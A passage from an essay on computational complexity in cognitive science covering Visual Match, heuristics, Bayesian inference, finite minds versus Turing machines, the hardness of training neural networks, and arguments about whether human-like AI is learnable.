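Rensink's *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (1989) gave a simpler proof. It starts from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items is worth at least a given amount without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a pixel, with its value as the product score and its weight as the difference score. Rensink allows a pixel to have many measurements, such as brightness, colour and depth. An item worth 3 that weighs 2 becomes a pixel with three measurements that are 1 in both images and two that are 1 in the test image and 0 in the goal. The products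 add up to 3 and the differences to 2. A selection of items then solves the knapsack problem exactly when the corresponding pixels make a match.

Tsotsos (1990), in *Analyzing vision at the complexity level*, treated this as strong evidence against bottom-up theories of vision, and claimed that the work grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paul Kube replied that it doesn't have to. Suppose the differences may add up to at most 2 and there are three pixels. P has brightness 3 in one image and 5 in the other, so its difference is 2 and its product is 15. Q has 2 and 3, for a difference of 1 and a product of 6. R has 3 and 4, for a difference of 1 and a product of 12. Kube's method keeps a record of the best total product so far for every allowed total difference:

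| Pixels considered | Difference of 0 | At most 1 | At most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| P, Q | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| P, Q, R | 0 | 12 | 18 |

For the last entry, the method either leaves R out and keeps 15, or takes R, which is worth 12, and adds 6, the best total found earlier for a limit of 1. The second choice gives 18, so the method finds, without trying every set, that Q and R together beat P.

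Each new pixel adds one row. If brightness runs from 1 to 4, the differences of 25 pixels can't add up to more than 75, so the table needs at most 76 columns and 1,900 entries, far fewer than 34 million. This doesn't prove that P = NP, because the number of columns grows with the limit itself, not with the number of digits needed to write it. A 20-digit limit could need 10^20 columns. Hard knapsack problems contain numbers that large, but the eye can't distinguish that many levels of brightness. For van Rooij, the case supports the looser thesis, with the largest brightness value as the small parameter.

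Tsotsos replied to Kube in *Is complexity theory appropriate for analyzing biological systems?* (1991), and conceded that the claim about exponential growth "sweeps much under the rug". But in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017), Tsotsos still argues that Kube's solutions, though valid, don't resemble anything in the brain or match the speed of human vision. This reply has some force, because Kube's table could need 25 billion entries for an image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, and filling it would take a month at 10,000 steps a second.

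Tsotsos concludes that the brain solves a different version of the problem. Neurons in the visual system respond to compact regions. An image of 1,000 pixels has 2^1,000 subsets of pixels but only about 32,000 compact regions. Attention narrows the choice further. Scattered patterns, such as a constellation among other stars, may need slower methods.

So the proof was correct, but it didn't show that bottom-up vision is impossible, because it relied on numbers that no eye receives. The case is also a problem for the argument about fast and slow thinking. Vision is a standard example of fast, automatic processing, yet one of its basic operations is NP-hard in its general form, just as finding the shortest rule is. We therefore can't use NP-hardness alone to sort tasks into fast and slow.

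### More processors and easier cases

Some theorists object that the brain does many things at once, while the usual analysis counts one step at a time. But a thousand processors can speed up a search by at most a factor of a thousand. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even if each could check 10,000 salads a second, far more than a real neuron could, the brain would search every combination of 56 ingredients in the time one such neuron takes to do so for 20. A bar with 100 ingredients would take the brain 47 million years. Van Rooij adds that if the number of processors grew exponentially with the problem, the search would run out of space instead of time. This reply is convincing for large problems, but handling 56 items instead of 20 might be enough for many of the problems people face.

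Others object that NP-hardness describes the worst case, and that the average case may be easy. Van Rooij replies that worst-case and average-case analysis often lead to the same conclusion. If exactly one subset of 50 items is right, finding it by trial and error takes up to 3,600 years in the worst case and 1,800 on average. This example assumes that every subset is equally likely to be right and that nothing guides the search, which is rarely true.

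Satisfiability shows how much the mix of cases matters. When formulas consist of randomly chosen conditions with three parts each, programs usually solve them easily if there are few conditions per variable, because most guesses leave room for a solution. The hardest of these formulas have around 4.3 conditions per variable. A theorist who claims that the average case is easy therefore has to describe the cases that people meet. Van Rooij recommends leaving very unlikely inputs out of the theory and analysing the worst case among the rest. If the remaining problem is tractable, NP-hardness no longer counts against the theory.

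### A heuristic solves a different problem

The most popular defence is that people use heuristics, which usually give a good answer. For example, in Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, people match the structure of one situation to that of another, as when they compare an atom with the solar system. Finding the best match is NP-hard. Arthur Markman and Gentner concluded that a realistic process has to simplify the search and risk missing the best match.

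Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that a theory contradicts itself if it claims that people solve a problem and that they do it with a heuristic that doesn't always solve it. Suppose a psychologist claims that people find the shortest rule, and that they do it with the greedy method. In the example of the six lessons, the first claim predicts "A and B" and the second predicts "A and B and C", so at least one of them must be wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that the psychologist drop the first claim and state the problem that the greedy method does solve.

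One possible answer is that a good heuristic makes too few mistakes to matter. Van Rooij and colleagues reply with a result by Uwe Schöning. If a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem failed on only a finite number of inputs, someone could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, and the heuristic plus the table would be a fast method that never failed. Unless P = NP, a fast heuristic must therefore fail on infinitely many inputs. This doesn't settle much about people, because infinitely many inputs can still be very rare, and all of them could be too long for a person to read in a lifetime. A theorist can also say that the theory was meant to cover only inputs that people meet. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this answer if the theorist specifies those inputs and shows that the restricted problem is tractable.

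The remaining disagreement is about what a computational-level theory is for. For van Rooij and colleagues, it describes the function that the mind computes. For many others, including Griffiths and colleagues in their work on symbols and networks, it describes the ideal solution, which the mind may only approximate. An ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it, as perfect play helps explain why chess players value their queens. But predicting people's mistakes takes a separate theory of the heuristic they use. A common defense of the ideal is that people behave "as if" they computed it. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues reply that such explanations must also meet the tractability constraint.

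### Approximate answers can be hard too

An approximation algorithm, unlike a heuristic, has a guaranteed limit on how far off its answer can be. The greedy learner is an approximation algorithm because the rule it finds is never longer than a known limit. Van Rooij does not object to theories that use such algorithms, as long as they state the tolerance as part of the problem, for example by claiming that people find a rule within that limit.

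For some problems, however, approximation is NP-hard too. One is Bayesian inference, which many theories of perception and reasoning rely on. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in Bayesian networks, such as the one linking rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard if the method has to work for every network. Chater and colleagues suggested in 2006 that the mind might use approximate methods like those in statistics and machine learning, but the 1993 result would apply to those methods too if they had to work for every network.

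The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes a fair coin that lands on true or false, and a final node is true whenever the formula is. Suppose a reasoner learns that the final node is true and has a fast method for estimating the probability that the first coin landed on true, with an error of less than 0.5.

1. If the rough answer is 0.5 or more, the real probability must be above 0. Some solution therefore has the first variable true, and the reasoner can safely set it to true.
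2. If the rough answer is below 0.5, the real probability must be less than 1. Some solution has the first variable false, and the reasoner can safely set it to false.
3. The reasoner keeps this choice, asks the same question about the second variable, and continues to the last one.
4. If the formula has a solution, the reasoner now has one, and can check it quickly. If the check fails, there is no solution.

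So a fast way to get even very rough probabilities would solve satisfiability, and with it every problem in NP.

The usual way to approximate a probability is to sample, which here means tossing all the coins many times and keeping the runs in which the final node is true. If the formula has 50 variables and one solution, the final node is true in about one run in a million billion. Sampling works well when the evidence is less surprising. If the evidence turns up in one run out of ten, 100,000 runs leave about 10,000 to count, which is enough to estimate a probability to within about one percentage point. Some exact methods are also fast for networks shaped nearly like trees. The proof therefore refutes the claim that people can approximate Bayesian inference in every network, but they may well do it in the networks they use.

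### Moving the search into evolution

Resource-rational theorists try to build the mind's computational limits into their theories from the start. In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's version, people look for the best trade-off between the quality of an answer and the time and effort needed to find it. Someone with a train to catch, for example, does well to accept a decent salad rather than look for the best one. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) describes the main objection, which comes from Gerd Gigerenzer and others. Every demand on time or effort that a theory takes into account makes the ideal harder to compute, so finding the best trade-off can take more work than finding the best answer. Lieder and Griffiths respond that people use a heuristic to choose among heuristics.

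Gigerenzer prefers to do without the ideal and describes the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each suited to certain situations. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, a person might ask which one is a capital, then which one has a famous football team, and stop at the first question that separates them. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that ignoring information in this way can make judgments more accurate. If so, the heuristic isn't an imperfect substitute for a better calculation, and the contradiction that van Rooij and colleagues found doesn't arise.

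However, the questions must first be put in a good order, which may be hard even though the heuristic is easy to use. Ten questions can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and van Rooij recounts that Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt proved in 1999 that finding the order that leads to the fewest mistakes is NP-hard.

Theorists on both sides often credit evolution with doing this work. Rich and colleagues modelled the task evolution would face and proved that it is intractable for resource-rational minds, toolboxes and minds made entirely of specialised modules. They conclude that these theories have moved the difficulty to another level without removing it.

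But the same replies apply to their proofs as to the others. Evolution didn't have to find a good toolbox for every possible environment. It had hundreds of millions of years to test many animals at once and keep any design that did better than its rivals. Still, the proofs show that a theorist can't assume evolution will always supply the right shortcuts. An explanation would have to identify what made the search manageable, as Kube did for vision by pointing to the small range of brightness.

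## The objection that human reasoning is finite and unlike a Turing machine

Proofs of NP-hardness are about inputs that can grow without limit, and they usually assume a Turing machine, an abstract computer with finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape to write on. People meet only inputs of limited size and have no such tape, so a critic can say that the proofs don't apply to people. The critic may mean that growth is irrelevant to a finite brain, that people have too little memory to work like a Turing machine, or that thinking isn't computation at all. These are separate objections, and the first is the hardest to answer.

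### A table with every answer

If there are only finitely many possible inputs, someone can work out the answer to each one in advance and store it in a table, and then nobody has to search. Programmers have done this for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and a table for all of chess would need roughly 10^44 entries.

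The same happens with the museum problem, which is to find the fewest guards who can watch every corridor from the rooms at its ends. Twenty rooms form 190 pairs, and each pair may or may not be joined by a corridor, so there are 2^190 possible floor plans.

| Rooms | Floor plans (entries in the table) | Groups of rooms (steps in a search) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 128 |
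| 10 | 35 trillion | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 10^57 | 1 million |

The table grows much faster than the search it would replace. For 20 rooms, trying every group takes under two minutes at 10,000 groups a second, while the table would have roughly as many entries as the Sun has atoms. Plans that differ only in room names could share an entry, but that would still leave about 6 × 10^38 entries.

A better version of the objection replaces the table with a special-purpose method. A Turing machine uses one procedure for inputs of every length. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, contrast this with non-uniform computation, where the procedure can change with input length, much as a society reorganises when it grows. Evolution or practice might have given people a fast procedure that works only up to 20 items. P ≠ NP would not rule this out, because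 it implies nothing about how hard the problem is at any particular length.

Computer scientists measure such a procedure by the size of a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations such as "and" and "or". Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most yes-or-no questions about n bits need roughly 2^n/n operations. For specific problems, though, the best general lower bound proved by 2022 was about 3.1 operations per bit. A floor plan with 20 rooms takes 190 bits, so the bound would be about 600 operations. Few computer scientists would expect a circuit that small to solve the museum problem, but they base this on the long failure to find fast methods, not on a theorem.

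### Which human inputs are small

Van Rooij agrees with the objection about small inputs and adds that nobody who equates tractability with polynomial time would dispute it. But for many cognitive tasks, the input as a whole is not small enough.

That makes it an empirical question about each task. A juror who weighs ten propositions has only 1,024 possible sets of verdicts to go through, but an adult has far more than ten beliefs. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the Big Bang, it couldn't have checked 138 independent beliefs for consistency. Truth tables are a crude method, and a modern solver would do much better on most sets of beliefs, but 138 is a tiny fraction of what anyone believes. Learning a grammar is also a large task, because children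 have to make sense of millions of words.

Seeing, remembering and acquiring a language all have large inputs, and people do them mostly without deliberating. Deliberate reasoning has much smaller inputs, limited to what a person can hold in mind or keep in view. The reply that human inputs are small is therefore most convincing for conscious problem-solving. This fits the last step of the argument, that people do symbolic search by deliberating, because searching through a few items is feasible even if the general problem is NP-hard.

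### Turing's model of a person with paper

The objection about memory overlooks where Turing machines came from. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared such a person to a machine with a finite number of conditions, and justified the definition by "the fact that the human memory is necessarily limited". The tape is the person's paper. Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, reprint the passage that gives the reasoning in full:

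1. The person writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. One long row of squares is enough.
2. There are finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
3. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
4. The person has finitely many "states of mind", for the same reason that there are finitely many symbols.
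5. The state of mind and the visible symbols determine the next step. The person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind.

A machine that adds 1 to a binary number shows how simple the states can be. It starts at the rightmost digit in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves one square left and stays in the same state. If it reads a 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and the same instructions work for a number with a million digits.

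Turing also saw that a person doing a calculation could keep track of it on paper instead of in their head. The person could stop after every step, write a note on how to continue, and forget about the calculation until the next sitting. Emil Post published a very similar model in the same year, with a worker who walks along a row of boxes and marks them. Post wanted it to have "psychological fidelity", and treated it as a hypothesis about the limits of human mathematical thinking that needed continual checking.

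A Turing machine therefore already models a finite mind with unlimited paper. The unlimited paper matters little to NP-hardness, because a machine that moves one square per step can use at most 10,001 squares in 10,000 steps. Limiting the paper can't make a problem easier, so if no Turing machine can solve a problem quickly in every case, neither can a person who works like one but has less paper.

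### Four items and a nested sentence

People can keep very little in mind without paper. In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people some coloured squares for a tenth of a second, blanked the screen for just under a second, and then showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed. People almost always noticed a change among up to three squares and did steadily worse from four upwards. Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments on short-term memory in 2001 and put the limit at about four items. But an item can be large, so someone who sees the dates 1492 and 1789 in the digits 1 4 9 2 1 7 8 9 has two items to remember instead of eight.

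A mind with a fixed amount of memory and no paper is a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string and can only change its state. No such machine can handle unlimited nesting. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether brackets match. There are eleven strings of 0 to 10 opening brackets, so two of them, say those with four and seven brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If four closing brackets follow, it has to give the same answer for both strings, and one of the answers is wrong.

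People reach their limit much sooner. In 2007 the linguist Fred Karlsson reported, from texts in seven European languages, that writers put clauses in the middle of other clauses at most three deep, and that speakers hardly ever go beyond one. Readers can also lose track without noticing. In 1999 Edward Gibson and James Thomas asked English speakers to rate sentences built like "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died", some with the middle verb left out. They rated the incomplete sentences no worse than the complete ones.

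One explanation is that speakers are finite automata. A machine needs only 15 states to remember whether each unfinished subject is singular or plural across three levels of nesting. Defenders of symbols argue instead that speakers know an unlimited rule but run out of memory. This explanation rests on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they manage to do with that knowledge.

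Both explanations fit the failures, but the rule is the shorter description because it is the same at any depth, whereas the automaton would need about two million states for 20 levels. The two can also be tested against each other. If people know the rule and lack only memory, pencil and paper should let them go deeper without further teaching, and this is what happens. Similarly, hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, because it takes 100 single-digit multiplications, but someone who learned the method on three-digit numbers can do it on paper.

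The distinction is less helpful when failures depend on more than memory. Shravan Vasishth and colleagues found in 2010 that German readers, who are used to clauses that end in several verbs, do notice the missing verb. Germans presumably don't have larger memories than English speakers, so part of the limit seems to depend on practice. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater trained small networks on nested sentences in 1999, and the networks had trouble with depth much as people do, although nobody had given them an unlimited rule. Griffiths and colleagues add that if people's trouble with deep nesting reflects memory and not a limit on productivity, some of the failures of networks on long inputs may too.

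### A short tape and slow steps

Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, propose how a brain could run a mental program. The basic unit is a production, a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the column adds up to ten or more, write the last digit and carry 1". Many productions compete at once, each through a group of neurons whose activity rises as the senses and memory supply evidence for it. The first group to reach a threshold wins, its action changes the contents of working memory, and the next competition begins. Working memory corresponds to the Turing machine's tape, and each round takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds.

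This would explain why a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel can be slow and serial. When people do two simple tasks at almost the same time, the second has to wait, even if one depends on hearing and the other on sight. Zylberberg and colleagues also describe recordings from monkeys that had to follow a curve to a coloured marker and then find a disc of the same colour. Neurons in the primary visual cortex began to respond more strongly to the curve after about 190 milliseconds and to the disc after about 435. But the steps can overlap. When people add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5, they seem to start comparing before they have finished adding.

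Because its tape holds only about four items, this machine is a finite automaton, though a very large one. If each of the four places can hold any of 30,000 words, working memory has 810 million billion possible states. Nobody could list what the machine does in each state, so rules are the only practical way to describe it. Zylberberg and colleagues leave open whether the brain can run nested programs, an ability that doubly nested sentences require.

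The speed of the steps gives a rough idea of how small an input must be for deliberate search. At four to ten steps a second, a person can take 2,400 to 6,000 steps in ten minutes. If a person could check one combination per step, that would cover every combination of 11 or 12 items. Paper removes the limit on memory but not on time, and eight hours of work would extend the search only to 16 to 18 items. Writing helps more by keeping solutions already found. Hamilton and colleagues describe it as an external memory that saves societies from working out the same answers again.

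### Thinking without computing

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that minds are dynamical systems, in which quantities change continuously and influence one another, rather than digital computers. His main example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, which closes a valve and slows the engine. The governor does this without symbols or separate steps, whereas a programmer might measure the speed, compare it with the target and calculate how far to move the valve.

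Some human behaviour fits this description well. When people wag their index fingers slowly, they can do so either in mirror image or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the parallel pattern becomes unstable and the fingers switch to mirror image. Scott Kelso and colleagues modelled this with an equation for a single quantity, the difference in timing between the two fingers.

Van Rooij distinguishes four things people may mean when they say that cognition isn't computation, and gives a different reply to each:

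- **Thinking doesn't use symbols.** Complexity theory doesn't require symbols. It applies to any system that turns inputs into outputs, including many dynamical models.
- **Thinking doesn't turn inputs into outputs.** A system might cycle through its states for ever without producing an answer. Van Rooij accepts that the analysis doesn't apply to such systems.
- **Brains produce outputs by non-computational means, so hard problems needn't be hard for them.** This may be so, but it explains little unless someone says what the means are.
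- **Computation is altogether the wrong way to think about minds.** Even then, tractability is a useful test of computational theories. If they keep failing it, that is evidence for the critics.

The concession about systems that never produce an answer covers the governor, and perhaps walking and balance. It doesn't cover a learner who has to find a rule that fits a set of examples, since that task has an input and an output. Simpler physical systems also give little support to the idea that brains might get around hardness by physical means. If you put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, the film joins the pegs in a network whose total length tends to be short. Finding the shortest network is NP-hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried this with a handful of pegs and found that the film sometimes settled into a longer network. The film stops wherever no small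 change would shorten it, and a person might similarly stop at a rule that is good enough.

### Symbols without an unlimited tape

People may think in symbols even if they aren't Turing machines. The machine that adds 1 would still manipulate symbols if its tape had only eight squares, although it would fail at 11111111. In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, people learned operations such as "swap the hat" and then mentally applied new sequences of them to a cartoon face. The face had three features with two options each, so there were only eight possible faces and a small finite automaton could do the task. But the operations were still discrete, reusable parts that people combined in new orders.

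Limited memory may even be a reason to use symbols. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* starts from the hypothesis that people store sequences of sounds as short expressions, built by joining, repeating and nesting simpler ones. The 16 sounds AABBAABBAABBAABB are too many to hold separately, but "two As, then two Bs, four times" is easy to remember. Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose in *Symbols and mental programs* that people have several internal languages of this kind, for domains such as mathematics, music and shape.

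A neural network can also do anything a Turing machine can, at least in idealised form. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this in the early 1990s for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Such a network can store its tape in the decimal places of a unit's activity. If the tape reads 3 7 2, the activity is 0.372. To write a 5 in front, the network adds 5 and divides by 10, which gives 0.5372. To read the 5 back, it multiplies by 10 to get 5.372, then subtracts the 5 to get 0.372 again. Two such numbers, one for each side of the current square, represent the whole tape.

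This requires unlimited precision. If noise blurs the third decimal place, the unit can hold only two digits, and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that networks with common kinds of noise can recognise no more than a finite automaton can. Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that networks with infinitely precise connections could do more than a Turing machine. Van Rooij questions the practical relevance of such results, because human brains may well lack infinite precision. Whether a system uses symbols and whether its memory is unlimited are therefore independent questions:

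| | Limited memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Productions with four items of working memory | Turing machine |
| Activity of units | Real, noisy neural network | Idealised recurrent network |

Some researchers think that real brains have something closer to a tape. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* endorses Randy Gallistel and Adam King's case for this. They argue that a machine without a memory it can write to needs a separate state for every combination of facts it may have to remember. A bird that hides food in any of 100 places would need 2^100 states to keep track of which are full, but it could store the same information with 100 marks that it can write and erase. This is a good argument about how a brain organises its memory, but that memory is still finite. The 100 marks have exactly 2^100 possible combinations, so a bird that uses them is still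 a finite automaton.

### Finiteness counts against both sides

The finiteness of human reasoning weakens both the hardness premise and the case for symbolic minds. The argument from productivity, that people need rules because there is no longest thought, ignores the limits of memory and lifespan. A critic who says that human inputs are too small for NP-hardness to matter should therefore also accept that people have finitely many thoughts and might manage without recursive rules. Anyone who dismisses the limits on nesting as mere performance can't object when complexity theorists ignore the limits on input size.

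The case for symbols can still rest on systematicity, which doesn't depend on having unlimited thoughts, and a claim about hardness can use actual numbers instead of a theorem about growing inputs. For example, trying all 362,880 assignments in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT at four to ten steps a second would take between 10 and 25 hours, even if each assignment took only one step. People who solve the puzzle usually need less than an hour, so they can't be trying the assignments one by one.

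## Whether learned features avoid the hard search

The fourth step of the argument is that fast thinking runs on learned features, because a brain has no time to search for symbolic models. This follows only if learned features are easier to find than symbolic models. But a network has to find them by adjusting its connections until its answers fit the examples, and in general that search is also NP-hard.

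### Three units are enough

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even for a network of three units. Two of the units receive all the inputs, and the third combines their outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. The training problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network reproduce a given list of labelled examples.

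The reduction starts from the problem of dividing a class into two teams so that no group of friends is entirely on one team. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every class. Suppose the children are Mia, Tom and Eva, and the groups of friends are Mia with Tom and Tom with Eva. The reduction turns each child into an input and this problem into six examples.

| Example | Mia | Tom | Eva | Label | Total in unit 1 | Total in unit 2 |
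|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Mia | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative | 3 | −1 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative | −1 | 3 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative | 3 | −1 |
| Mia and Tom | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive | 2 | 2 |
| Tom and Eva | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive | 2 | 2 |

The teacher can put Tom on one team and Mia and Eva on the other. Each team then gets its own unit, with a weight of −1 for each child on that team, 3 for each of the others, and a threshold of −0.5. The third unit fires only if both of the others do, so the network gets every example right.

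Weights that fit the examples also give the teacher a valid division. For each child alone, at least one unit must reject the example, and the teacher can put the child on that unit's team. If a unit rejected both Mia alone and Tom alone, it would have to reject the two together, because their negative weights add up. But "Mia and Tom" is a positive example, so no team can contain a whole group of friends. Blum and Rivest add six more examples to stop the third unit from combining the other two in another way.

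Accepting some errors doesn't necessarily help. Stephen Judd had already shown that, for some networks, it is NP-hard to get even two-thirds of the examples right. Abrahamsen, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, shows that keeping the total error below a limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is probably not in NP. One difficulty is that the right weights may have endless decimals, so nobody can write them out in full for someone to check.

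As with rules, the difficulty of the search depends on the format. DasGupta (1995) extends the hardness result to three-unit networks whose units respond continuously, but finds that training takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. DasGupta (1994) reports that an exact fit is trivial to find for some smooth units.

Blum and Rivest also show how to avoid the hard search for a network whose third unit fires when exactly one of the other two does. That happens when the other two units' totals, measured from their thresholds, have opposite signs, so that their product is negative. This product expands into a weighted sum of the inputs and of pairs of inputs multiplied together. A single unit that receives these inputs and products can therefore fit the same examples, and a standard method finds its weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs, it needs about 5,000 weights. The larger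 model is easier to find, just as a longer rule was easier to find than one made of three "and" parts joined by "or".

### Learning to behave like people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that learning to behave like people from examples of human behaviour is intractable, whatever the method. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program below a certain length that behaves roughly as people do.

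The task is easier than any real engineer's. The examples contain no errors or bias, a suitable program definitely exists, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The program also only has to beat random guessing by a small margin. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them in a given situation, a random guess is human-like 20% of the time. For situations that take 100 bits to describe, a program that was human-like 20.01% of the time could be good enough.

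The proof builds on Hirahara's 2022 work on short, fast programs, which also showed that it is intractable to distinguish data whose labels a short, fast program predicts perfectly from data whose labels no short program predicts noticeably better than chance. The rest is an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose some fast method can learn human-like behaviour.
2. Take labelled data of either kind, and give the method each item as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour".
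3. Do this several times, test the resulting programs on new items, and keep the best one.
4. If a short program can predict the labels, the best one will almost certainly beat chance. If no short program can, it won't.
5. So the method would quickly distinguish the two kinds of data, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves quite differently from people. The theorem would also count against step four, because it covers every kind of learner, including one that uses learned features.

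Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. The data there can come from any process that a fast program could simulate, and need not resemble anything people do, so a method could learn human behaviour and still fail on such data. The same proof would imply that nothing can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, and that no network can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million images, although researchers trained a network to do this in 2012.

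Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does include such data, since people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, even encrypting a message. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the written steps, and that the problem is artificial if they don't, because nobody expects a learner to predict an encrypted message without the key.

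Guerzhoy's objection is right, and it matches the advice van Rooij and colleagues gave psychologists in 2012, which was to specify the inputs people meet and analyse the restricted problem. Neither side has done this for human behaviour, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that nobody can call human-like AI inevitable without a method that is sure to produce it. Their prediction that the performance of such systems "cannot scale up" looks much weaker now. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and one found the core of the new method for 3-SAT without human input, although solving a mathematical problem is different from behaving like a person.

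### Giving every link a strength

Networks learn a great deal even though fitting one is NP-hard, partly because the world has a helpful structure. A video of a ball rolling off a table contains millions of numbers, but most of them follow from a few variables, such as the ball's position and speed and the direction of the light. Each variable directly affects only a few others, so one can draw such a world as a sparse graph, with a node for each variable and a link wherever one affects another.

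A learner doesn't know the graph in advance, so it would have to work out which links exist. Twenty nodes allow about 10^57 graphs, and the learner can't approach the right one gradually, because a link is either there or not. It would also have to work out how each node affects the next, which could follow any formula.

Neural networks replace both searches with the adjustment of numbers. A network uses one very flexible formula with many adjustable numbers instead of looking for the right formula. It also includes every link from the start, instead of choosing links, and gives each a strength, with 0 meaning that the link has no effect. Replacing a yes-or-no choice with a sliding scale in this way is called a continuous relaxation. It allows networks to learn by gradient descent, a method that makes many small adjustments to the numbers.

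Suppose a gardener wants to know whether water or music makes a plant grow. The plant grows 2 cm on a day with both, 2 cm with water alone, and not at all with music alone or with neither. Gradient descent can start by giving each cause a strength of 0. At each step, it adds up the prediction errors from the days a cause was present and adds a quarter of the total to that cause's strength.

| Steps | Strength of water | Strength of music |
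|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.563 | 0.406 |
| 10 | 1.944 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 1.997 | 0.003 |

Gradient descent at first credits music with some of the growth that water caused, because music and water occurred together on one day. Later steps remove that credit. With 50 possible causes, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations to test, but gradient descent would adjust only 50 strengths at each step.

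The drawback is that the link to music never quite disappears. In a network with millions of links, almost all end up with some strength, so nobody can simply read off the few that matter. Training also keeps only one set of strengths, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every possible graph.

Losing sparseness also has a benefit. Besides its few main causes, the world has endless minor ones, such as a draught or a scuff on the ball, and a network with many weak links can capture some of them. Another argument for keeping every link applies to computers but not to brains, because it depends on graphics processors, which multiply full tables of numbers very quickly and gain little from scattered zeros.

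The plant is an easy case because its growth is a weighted sum, and for such sums small steps lead to the best strengths. With more units between the causes and the effect, the steps can get stuck, and the worst cases are NP-hard, as Blum and Rivest proved. Relaxation doesn't remove this hardness, but it gives the learner a direction to move in, which helps if small improvements lead towards a good solution.

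### Finding a program without listing programs

Training can also give a network an orderly structure. The 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that networks succeed because training finds simple algorithms built from reusable parts. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every program that fits the data and, like the program-induction models, favours shorter ones. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but under the essay's hypothesis, gradient descent arrives at similar programs without listing the candidates.

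The essay's clearest example is a small network that adds numbers from 0 to 112 as a clock adds hours. On a clock, five hours after 9 is 2. In the network's task the count starts again after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. Researchers trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did no better than chance on the rest, so it had presumably memorised the training pairs. After much more training, its score on the other pairs jumped to nearly perfect.

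By then the network was representing numbers as angles. On a clock, 9 o'clock is a turn of 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, a full circle plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which has its maximum, 1, at the right answer.

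With only one dial, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. On a dial that turned 40 times as fast, that neighbouring number would score −0.61.

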